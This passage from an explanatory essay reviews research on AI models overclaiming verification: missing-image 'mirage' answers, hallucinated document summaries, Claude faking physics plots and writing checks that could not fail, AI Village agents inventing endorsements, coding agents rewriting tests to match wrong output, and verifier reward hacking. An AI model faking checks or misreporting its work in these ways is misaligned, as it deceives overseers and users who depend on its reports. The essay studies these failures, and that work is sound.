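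The models also scored surprisingly well without images on general and medical tests that were supposed to require them. In the most extreme case, the researchers' own model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. The questions must contain clues to their answers. For example, a model given the invented question "Which bone is broken in this X-ray?" can infer that a bone is broken and guess one that often breaks. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model used the images.

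When the researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, the models scored markedly lower, even though they had the same information about the question in both conditions. *MIRAGE* suggests that an open request to guess makes a model answer more conservatively. Neither condition assigned the model a role, so the result doesn't bear directly on role prompts. It does show that a change in wording can affect accuracy as well as what a model claims to have seen. It also means that a test that counts only correct answers can favour a model that behaves as if it can see.

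*MIRAGE* calls for private tests without such clues. A later study, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), gives an idea of how much the clues help. It tested five commercial models on questions from ten subject areas without the images, and at least one model answered correctly on 46.1 per cent of the questions. That measure is generous, because if five people guessed at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one was right would be 76 per cent. The accuracy that models gained from seeing the image is more informative, and it ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one subject area to 77.3 in another. In the first area, a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model used the image.

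The same study offers a possible reason for the bias towards disease. People tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy. A model that fills in a missing image with a typical one from its training data would tend to report something noteworthy too.

A user who has attached nothing can tell immediately that a description is invented. The danger is greater when an upload fails without warning, because the user then reads the description as if it were about their own picture. If the image did arrive, the answer alone can't show whether the model used it. The researchers behind *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compare two responses to the same question q:

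r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

Here M is the model, x is the image and ∅ means no image. They call it mirage behaviour when the model gives an answer that seems to rest on an image even when it was given none. OpenAI has run its own missing-image test, and a user can run one by asking the same question in a new chat without the picture. If the description stays the same, the picture may have contributed nothing, but the test isn't conclusive. A model might guess that a chest X-ray is normal without seeing it, and it might say the same after examining an X-ray that really is normal.

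### Answers that go beyond the documents

A model can also have the right documents and still say more than they support. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this on a task reporters might give a chatbot. They collected 300 documents about the US attempt to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments to one asking for points from a single court case, with page numbers for the testimony.

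The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave ten responses while the others gave fifteen each. One of the researchers checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them.

| Tool | Responses | With a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
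| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 3 |

In their text, Hagar and colleagues attach the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini to the wrong tools. The table matches counts to tools based on the number of responses each tool gave. This also implies 36 hallucinations in total, which fits their statement that the five worst hallucinations made up 14 per cent.

In one of those five, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation by American lawmakers for Chinese policy, but the document it cited did not contain this claim. Most of the errors were subtler. The tools presented opinions as facts. For example, they restated a view about TikTok's dangers that a senator had expressed at a hearing as a fact about TikTok. They also added descriptions of the documents, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience".

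That last example shows how strict the standard was. A newspaper article probably is for a general audience, so the description is unsupported but may well be true. Losing track of who said something is more serious for a reporter, because readers judge a warning about TikTok differently if they know it comes from a politician who wants to ban it. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the models invented interpretations and not facts, but the results are a little worse than this suggests, since several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations.

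Failed retrieval can't explain all of these errors. ChatGPT and NotebookLM search a collection for relevant passages, so the model may never have received the important part. But Gemini received every document in full and still hallucinated in six of its fifteen responses. The size of the collection can't explain all of the errors either. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors when asked to compare two particular documents, even in the smallest collection, which had only ten.

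These errors would not show up in a tool log, which would record that the software had supplied the documents. The reader has to find the passage behind a statement and check who made the claim and whether it was worded as firmly as in the answer. This is quicker with NotebookLM, which cites its sources. Hagar and colleagues believe that these citations also explain its lower rate of hallucination. That is plausible, but the tools differ in other ways, and chance could easily explain the difference between two responses in fifteen and six in fifteen.

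## A physics paper in which Claude reported checks it had not made

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent two weeks in December 2025 supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a particle physics calculation that he might have given to a second-year graduate student. He is proud of the resulting paper, but in *Vibe physics* (2026) he lists "honest verification" among the things Claude is bad at. He writes that Claude "says 'verified' when it hasn't actually checked".

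### The task and the rules

When electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, other particles spray out. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 when all the particles fly along one line and 1 when they fly out evenly in all directions. For three particles of negligible mass,

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

where each x is a particle's energy divided by half the total energy, so the three add up to 2. C is largest when each x is 2/3, which gives 6 × (1/3)³ ÷ (2/3)³ = 3/4. A higher value requires a fourth particle.

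Physicists can't calculate exactly how often each value of C occurs, so they add up a series of ever smaller corrections. This method fails near C = 3/4, because the first term drops abruptly to zero there and the next one grows without limit just above it. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest parts of all the later terms, which produces a smooth curve. Schwartz and two colleagues had already done this for two similar quantities in an earlier paper. Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, one of the project's working files, is Claude's review of that paper.

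Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all failed. He then coached Claude under a set of rules. He could only type prompts into Claude Code, a tool in which the model reads and writes files and runs programs. He could not edit the files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini if those also came only from text prompts. The three models helped draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude wrote up each task in a separate file. The paper went through more than 110 drafts.

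Claude could open its files and run its programs, so a missing tool can't explain its false reports, though it might explain those of the early version of o3. An assigned role probably can't explain them either. Schwartz compares Claude to a student throughout, but he doesn't tell it to act as one in any of the prompts he quotes.

### Skipped tasks and altered plots

When a model reports a successful check, it may have skipped the check, done it too badly to reveal an error, or altered the result so that it passed. Claude did all three at different times.

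Claude finished seven of the 14 tasks in Stage 1 of the plan and announced that it was ready for Stage 2. When Schwartz objected, it replied, "You're absolutely right! Stage 1 has 14 tasks, not 7." Claude evidently hadn't compared its finished work with the plan. This was the easiest failure to catch, because each finished task left a file and anyone could count the files without knowing physics.

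By 22 December Claude had produced a professional-looking draft, with plots in which the theory matched a computer simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch. Comparing a theory with a simulation is normally a good check, because a mistake in the theory should make the curves disagree. But if Claude tunes the parameters until the curves agree, their agreement is not evidence that the theory is right. A tool log would not have settled whether the check was sound, since Claude really had run the simulation.

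Claude corrected these errors. After a few more days, Schwartz asked it to double-check, and it could find no others. He then had it plot the prediction with an uncertainty band. The calculation uses three energy scales: hard, jet and soft. The exact answer would not depend on these scales, so physicists vary them and draw a band around the resulting curves to show how far off the prediction might be. Schwartz told Claude to vary all three. Claude decided the hard variations were too large and dropped them. It then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

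Leaving out variations can never widen such a band, so the plot risked overstating the precision of the prediction. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), restores the hard variations. It uses a grid of 495 combinations of settings and gives an uncertainty of about 15 to 20 per cent near the shoulder, the awkward region around 3/4. The correct plot looks much like the faked one, so a reader could not have told them apart by eye.

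Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". He could establish that Claude faked results by inspecting the work, but he inferred what it hoped. Claude's confessions ("I was just masking the problem") don't establish a motive either, since Schwartz found that Claude, when pressed, would eventually give him whatever answer he seemed to want.

### Checks that could not fail

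Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its formulas gave the right terms when expanded as an ordinary series. Claude kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. When he challenged one of them, Claude conceded that the document "invents terms not in our paper". Claude also quoted a passage from it in which some coefficients were "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition, so those coefficients couldn't be used to test that condition.

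Claude's code had a similar flaw. Claude had simplified the resummation formula to

resummed result = singular part × damping factor

where the singular part contains the terms that blow up near 3/4. One standard test is to switch the resummation off and see whether the singular part comes back. Switching it off sets the damping factor to 1, so this formula passes automatically, even if the physics is wrong. Schwartz spent hours debugging before Claude admitted, "I cheated!"

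The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else in the paper depends. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. H describes the initial collision, J_q and J_g describe the narrow jets of particles that come from quarks and gluons, and S describes the low-energy radiation around them. After a standard mathematical transformation, the parts simply multiply:

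R̃(ν) = (1/ν) · H · J̃_q² · J̃_g · S̃

Claude had copied its formula from a different physical system without adapting it, so J was wrong. Schwartz didn't spot the error straight away, and it took him hours to confirm. He then told Claude that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the formula, but it had not found the error by itself.

The 22 December draft, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), predates the new jet function and contains a claim that the formula had been tested. H, J and S each depend on an arbitrary energy scale, and this dependence must cancel in their product, so H and J predict a number that describes how S changes with the scale. According to the draft, a direct calculation of S gave the predicted number, 12C_F + 2β₀, "providing a nontrivial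 check of the factorization formula". (C_F, C_A and β₀ are standard constants of the theory.) In the final paper the number is 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3, and the direct calculation again agrees with the prediction.

The two versions may define the number differently, in which case the comparison proves little. If they define it the same way, the first "direct calculation" matched a prediction from a faulty formula, which an independent calculation would be unlikely to do. Schwartz does not discuss this pair of results. The passage about constructed coefficients refers to Appendix B, which is the direct calculation in the December draft, but he doesn't say which draft the passage was about.

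### What helped

Claude checked its work better when Schwartz told it what to compare. Before each new section of the paper, he had it go through its task files one by one, and it often found formulas in the draft that didn't match its notes. He also named the standard tests in the field, which Claude hadn't thought to run. Each one exposed bugs and took about five minutes, while a student who didn't know the test might have needed two weeks.

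He also asked Claude to verify every step line by line, and to "check again" until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after the first error. Repeating the check is sensible, but Claude had reported finding nothing new while the central formula was still wrong.

In the project's standing instructions, Schwartz banned phrases such as "this becomes" when Claude used them to skip steps. Claude had to "either show the calculation or say 'I don't know.'" Schwartz reports that such instructions helped "a little, but not enough".

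His other main safeguard was to use models from different developers. He had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, then gave the calculations to GPT and Gemini to check. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, for S, after Claude had asserted, without deriving it, that soft radiation raises C in direct proportion to its energy. The increase is actually quadratic in the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the three jets. A linear relationship holds for thrust, one of the quantities in the earlier paper, so Claude may have carried it over.

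Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he still found a few calculations in which all three had missed terms. None of them seemed to know how to correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinite terms together with certain constants, and they could not get rid of a leftover log(4π). If three checkers each miss one error in five and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Models that learned from many of the same textbooks probably miss some of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

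### How far to trust the account

Schwartz stands behind the result. The paper contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that physicists can test against data, and he says that others are already using it. He estimates that the project would have taken him and a second-year student one to two years, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. The solo estimate implies that he finished roughly six to eleven times faster with AI, but the comparison is rough because nobody did the project both ways.

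In the paper, Schwartz accepts full responsibility for its content. He wanted to name Claude as a co-author, and did so in the December draft, but the site where he posted the final version does not allow it. The final version instead states that Claude "performed all calculations", including the one for S, although by Schwartz's own account GPT solved that integral. He thanks GPT and Gemini in the paper for "helpful contributions", but he slightly overclaims in crediting Claude with all the calculations.

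All of this comes from one expert working with one model on one problem. Schwartz did not count how often Claude's verification claims were true. He also didn't repeat the project without the written rule or without the other models, so we can't tell how much either helped.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published Schwartz's article as one of the first pieces on its new science blog, and it has an obvious interest in a story about a tenfold speed-up. Schwartz is also enthusiastic about AI. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) quotes him telling a physics conference, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." These interests are a reason to be cautious about the speed-up, but they make the failures more believable, because neither Anthropic nor Schwartz had much to gain from inventing them.

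### Invented endorsements in the AI Village

Schwartz's project involved both false reports and poor physics. False reports are easier to separate from the quality of the work in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

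One of the agents, Claude Opus 4.1, had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Heifer International was the only charity to answer, and it sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents exaggerated the claim further as they repeated it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally".

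Sonnet's first mistake was poor reasoning about an email. Opus's mistake is harder to excuse, because its memory file, which the software included in every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, they invented testimonials from teachers and figures for how many people were playing, even though this time no misleading message had prompted them. In its reasoning before one of the promotional emails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted only that it needed growth metrics "to demonstrate relevance".

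These claims don't depend on whether the benefits tool worked, since Heifer would not have endorsed it either way. The agents made false reports, but Tekofsky found no statement in their reasoning that they intended to lie. Like Claude, GPT-5 invented endorsements, though it sent only seven emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. The agents chose how many emails to send and to whom, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

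### Honest reports of weak research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the reverse. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credits for using the model and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' attempt as they would a conference submission. The attempts scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

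Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw outputs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. In one run, a new result seemed to overturn the paper's negative finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

The paper that scored 1 was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become inaccurate on new data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy but called the paper's honesty "commendable". The agent overclaimed knowledge by drawing a conclusion its experiments did not support, but it reported the experiments themselves truthfully.

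The agents also had other AI systems and a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper review their drafts. In fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents needed to rethink the research, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. The checks took place and the verdicts were right, although a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

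Each main agent could delegate work to subagents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been told to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. The instruction led to real checking here, although the count would not include a false report that both the main agent and the researchers missed. The main agents may have done better than Schwartz's Claude partly because they were checking subagents' work, while it was usually checking its own. They also ran a newer model, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

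## Models told to check, and what they checked

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study caught five false reports after they were told to double-check, while in Schwartz's work, Claude reported checks that it had skipped or botched. A research project has too many steps for a reader to see exactly what the model needed to check. This is easier to see in Bronder's tables, which each have one missing entry that the model could look up.

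### One missing entry

In one of these tables, a candidate qualifies only if three fields all say YES. The model must name a candidate only if exactly one qualifies. Two of the five candidates matter:

| Candidate | First field | Checksum matches | Third field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | YES | YES | YES |
| Emma | YES | NOT_SUPPLIED | YES |

If Emma's missing entry is NO, only Lucas qualifies and the right answer is "Lucas". If it is YES, both qualify and the right answer is that the table does not establish a candidate. Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that a YES would make Emma a second qualifier. It then excluded her because it could not confirm the YES, and reported Lucas as established. In effect, it treated the missing entry as NO, although the prompt had warned against this.

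Qwen made the call in 469 of 512 responses and gave an unsupported definite answer in 33, or 6.4 per cent. Gemma 4 made the call all 512 times. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced the failure in Qwen did so in only one run. The rate also varied between experiments, so 6.4 per cent is not a fixed property of the model. In an earlier experiment with different prompts, Qwen gave unsupported answers in 21 of 64 cases, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

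When Bronder replayed the 33 failures, the three possible tool responses differed by a single character, a code letter defined in the prompt.

| Code in the Lucas and Emma case | Meaning | Qwen's new answer | Result over all 33 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Emma's entry is YES | Not established | Withdrew all 33 answers |
| A | Emma's entry is NO | Lucas | Kept all 33 answers |
| U | No value supplied | Lucas | Kept all 33 answers |

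Bronder changed the meanings of A, B and C from prompt to prompt, so Qwen could not have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. Qwen also needed the missing fact to make the corrections. The extra turn alone can't explain them, because the uninformative response provided one too. All the corrections went from a definite answer to "not established", so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would also give up an overcautious answer when new evidence supported a definite one.

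### Detecting an unsupported answer without knowing the right one

Bronder's automatic rule asks whether the missing entry could change the answer. Let V be the visible table and A(V, x) the correct answer if the missing entry is x. For the table above,

A(V, NO) = Lucas

A(V, YES) = not established

The two results differ, so Qwen's answer of "Lucas" was unsupported. If Emma's third field had been NO, she would have failed regardless of the missing entry. Both results would then have been "Lucas", and that answer would have passed the rule without a lookup. The rule does not depend on the model's reasoning, its stated confidence or the true value of the entry.

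Bronder tried the rule on the 64 cases from the earlier experiment. Qwen had looked up the value itself in 41 and answered "not established" in two. In the other 21, the rule made the lookup and sent Qwen the result. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to all 64. Qwen had already guessed 11 of the 21 correctly, and those answers stayed the same but were now supported by evidence.

The rule works because a program can list every possible value of the missing entry and calculate the answer for each. Some ordinary questions are nearly as simple. When the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, the answer could only be yes or no, and ChatGPT had not looked the case up. But a model may know a famous case from its training, and no program can easily tell whether it does. Most questions also depend on more than one missing fact. Bronder did not measure how often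 the rule would trigger needless lookups in ordinary use, even for the artificial tables.

### Two local models and a private archive

Bronder is an independent researcher who ran both models on his own workstation, using two families of artificial tables. He ran Gemma with sampling settings chosen for Qwen, not the ones Google recommends. Every table he gave Gemma in the 512-response test was missing a relevant entry. Gemma may call a tool only when it needs a missing value, or it may call any tool it has. Tests on tables with no relevant gaps would show which explanation is right.

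The study counts answers labelled "established", not sentences such as "I have checked". An informal review of Qwen's reasoning did find six cases where the model stated the likely result of a lookup it never made. Bronder leaves this count out of his statistical claims because he did not keep the script or the case-by-case coding.

He is open about how much AI models contributed, including to drafting the paper. He wrote a script that recalculates more than 60 of the paper's counts from the stored responses, and he reports that it found no discrepancies. But the archive was still private when he released the paper in August 2026, so outside readers could not repeat the check.

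### Tests that passed on wrong code

Qwen failed by skipping a check, but Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied agents that ran checks and still submitted wrong programs. The tasks used the finite element method, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Six models attempted each of 17 tasks five times in each of two agent systems, for a total of 1,020 trials. The agents could write tests, run them and revise their code. The researchers then compared each submitted program with a reference program.

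The agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (about 27 per cent) were wrong. The analysis found some form of checking in all 249 failed trials. One of the two systems partly ensured this by refusing a submission until the agent had run some code. The other had no such rule, but its agents still made checks in every failed trial. A log entry showing that tests had run would therefore not have exposed these failures without someone also looking at what the tests covered.

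| Weakness in the agent's checking | Failed trials | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent treated general consistency checks as proof | 175 | 70.3% |
| The code and the test shared an error or untested assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after testing and did not retest it | 15 | 6.0% |
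| The test was too lenient to detect a meaningful error | 11 | 4.4% |

A trial can appear in several rows, and 137 trials appear in both of the first two. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In another, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its equations had the expected symmetry, a symmetry that many wrong programs also have. In a third, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was trying to predict, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

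Kimi K3 made a less obvious mistake when writing a program to calculate the stress in a metal that gets stronger as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted one of the material parameters, both in the code and when calculating the results its tests should expect. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks. Similarly, if a programmer mistakes a circle's diameter for its radius in both a program and its test, the two areas will match, but both will be four times too large.

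A simple calculation shows how little such a test is worth. Suppose that a program is right with probability p before testing, that a right program always passes, and that a wrong one passes with probability m. After a pass, the probability that the program is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

With p = 0.7 and m = 0.2, a pass raises the probability to about 0.92. If the test repeats the program's mistake, m = 1 and the probability stays at 0.7. More tests or a more precise match would not help if every test contained the same mistake.

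In a different task, Kimi K3 began with a correct expected stress and found that its program gave a different value. It then replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's wrong output. Like Claude, which adjusted parameters until Schwartz's plots agreed, it removed evidence of an error.

The categories are less certain than the count of wrong programs. Three language models classified each trial and chose identical sets of labels in only 104. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the other 145. Agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa. The judges also had information about how each program had failed, which makes it easy to say in hindsight that the agent should have tested a distorted shape. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks for correct programs, which may often have been just as narrow, so the percentages don't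 show how much each weakness contributed to failure.

### Verification in teams of agents

Developers of multi-agent systems often assign one model to check the others' work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. Their widely used list of failures distinguishes "no or incomplete verification", where a check is missing or unfinished, from "incorrect verification", where a check approves a wrong result.

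*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown by label in which incomplete verification makes up 8.2 per cent of failures and incorrect verification 9.1 per cent. It also makes the comparison with successful runs that the finite element study lacks:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
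| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition of an incorrect verification, so it is weaker evidence that bad checks cause failure than it first appears. If an agent approves a wrong final answer, that approval counts as an incorrect verification. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained an incorrect verification, so a good result does not show that the checking was good.

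Dividing work among agents also creates new ways to report a check that nobody made. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "filing on unchecked corroboration" as a failure and describes it as more acute when each agent holds private information. The Heifer endorsement in the AI Village grew in a similar way, as agents repeated each other's claims instead of rereading the charity's email.

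A verifier can also reject a proof without having checked it. *Viva La Vida* (2026), on agents searching for mathematical proofs, traces its verification failures to two rules in combination. One made the system "fail closed", which normally means that it treats an error in the checking process as a rejection. The other required the verifiers to be unanimous. Under rules like these, a single verifier crash is enough to reject a sound proof. If three verifiers each crash 5 per cent of the time, independently, the system rejects 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent of sound proofs for this reason alone. Worse, the verifier's output contaminated the memory that guided later attempts.

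Hamdi and colleagues gave a separate tester much more power than a role title alone provides. One model wrote the program, and another tested it without seeing the source code or the coder's conversation. The tester kept adding tests and sent back written criticism, and only it could approve a submission. In one trial, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known solution to within about 0.00000000001 but was still wrong. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other shapes and loads, then shifted the structure's whole edge by the same amount. Every point should have moved by that amount, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it.

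When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 92.9 per cent of programs were correct. When they swapped roles, 88.2 per cent were. When each model wrote its programs in a single attempt without running any code, 87.1 per cent of Fable's and 82.4 per cent of Astra's were correct. The researchers did not test either model working alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so some or all of the improvement may come from running code rather than from the second model. Of 170 programs, the testers approved 16 that were wrong.

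The study also suggests that a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it can check other models' work. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked 15 models to write tests that would accept a correct program and reject several faulty ones. Fable wrote the best programs of all the models, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54.1 per cent of its programs right, and 74.3 per cent of its tests succeeded.

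### Changing who appears to have made the claim

A checker may also treat the same mistake differently depending on where it comes from. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* using the labels that chat software attaches to messages. These labels are different from role prompts and mark whether a text comes from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself.

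The researchers planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In the other conditions they also repeated the statement, character for character, in a message from the user, a calculator's response or a block of system memory. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly rejected the statement. These are the results for two models on 30 arithmetic problems each:

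| Source of the wrong statement | Qwen2.5-72B: named the error / right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: named the error / right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7% / 76.7% | 0.0% / 70.0% |
| Also a user message | 43.3% / 86.7% | 60.0% / 80.0% |
| Also a tool response | 43.3% / 76.7% | 3.3% / 86.7% |
| Also system memory | 70.0% / 80.0% | 86.7% / 56.7% |

In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside source significantly increased how often the model named the error. But for the two models in the table, no change in final accuracy was statistically significant. When the mistake appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama never named it, yet still reached the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The model often corrected the calculation without saying so. This is the reverse of overclaiming, and it means that a reply that reports no error is weak evidence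 that the model failed to check.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can more easily reject a statement when it arrives separately, from outside. Two controls with Qwen support this. Repeating the mistake inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3 per cent. General warnings that the model's reasoning might contain errors produced rates between 0 and 23.3 per cent.

The conclusion that the message label explains most of the difference is a little too strong. A system message with a nonsense tag in place of "memory" got 30 per cent, no better than the 33.3 per cent for square brackets with no label. The word "memory" seems to matter more here than the system label. But the user message also raised the rate, and it contained no special word.

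The tests were narrow. The researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to name the planted error when it wasn't asked for an audit. Most of the models were also fairly old. In a small extra test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, whatever its source.

Chen and colleagues also changed the instruction about checking, without giving Qwen a new identity. When they told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the share of final answers that adopted the false statement rose from 3.3 to 70 per cent. Any experiment on the words "you are the verifier" would therefore have to separate the effect of the title from that of the instruction it implies.

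### Verifiers that report faults that do not exist

A verifier can also overclaim by inventing errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. At first, the training rewarded the verifier for matching a human expert's score:

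R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here, s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. Suppose the expert gives a proof 0 because step four doesn't follow. A verifier that also gives 0, but blames an imaginary error in step two, earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the full reward. Answer-only grading has the same weakness, since it rewards a model that invents program output but reaches the correct number.

The remedy was a second model, a meta-verifier, that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's score, R_meta, multiplies the verifier's reward, so a verifier whose explanation scores 0 now gets no reward. The average quality of the verifier's explanations, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed equally accurate. But the same meta-verifier also supplied the feedback in training, so the verifier may have learned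 partly to write explanations that this particular model scores highly.

Shao and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work. It tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a self-assessment after each proof, with the reward

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_score R_meta

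provided that the reply has the required format. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_score measures how closely the model's own score matches it. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it admits the fatal flaw and explains it properly, it gets 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Honesty pays when the proof fails, but success pays more.

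The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human got 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grading. On the hardest problems, the same model wrote many proofs and checked each one 64 times. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

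The earlier version was also told to assess its own proofs, and it usually rated them favorably. Training made that instruction much more useful. The training improved both the model's mathematical ability and its honesty about mistakes, so this doesn't show what a verifier role contributes by itself.

### An experiment that would isolate the role

None of these studies changed only the role prompt and then counted false claims of checking. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, the tester had different information and powers from the coder. In the environmental-science study, the "code generator" persona came with other changes to the prompt, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than false claims. To learn whether the words "you are the verifier" or "you are a research expert" cause overclaiming, researchers would have to test prompts with and without those words while keeping the model,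 task, tools and computing budget the same.

Bronder's tables would be a good starting point, because the model can't infer the missing entry without a lookup and the software records every lookup. Each model would get the same tables under several prompts: no role, the verifier role, the expert role, and an irrelevant role of similar length, such as "you are the archivist". Another prompt would tell the model to check missing entries but give it no role. Every prompt would end with a request to answer and to describe what it did. Some tables should be complete, to catch a model that calls the tool even when no entry is missing, and some lookups should return nothing.

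The researchers would have to count lookups as well as claims, since a role could increase both. These invented results for 100 responses under each prompt show why:

| | No role | "You are the verifier" |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the missing entry | 60 | 75 |
| Claimed to have checked it | 50 | 90 |
| Claimed to have checked it without a lookup | 5 | 20 |

The verifier role led to more real checks here, but also to four times as many false claims of checking. The share of claims that were false rose from 10 to 22 per cent, so "I checked" was less reliable from the verifier than from the model without a role. If simply telling the model to check had the same effect, the role would not be the cause.

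The experiment would need a reasonable number of tables. If false claims occurred in 6 per cent of responses without a role and 12 per cent with one, researchers would need about 350 independent responses per prompt for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They should also try several wordings of each role, since replacing a nonsense tag with the word "memory" in Chen and colleagues' experiment raised the rate at which Qwen named an error from 30 to 70 per cent.

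## Whether an expert prompt makes a model more accurate

Chatbot guides often recommend opening with a role prompt such as "You are an expert in biology". Models learn from text by both specialists and people who are guessing, so mentioning expertise might lead a model to imitate the specialists. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions with and without the role and marking the answers against a key.

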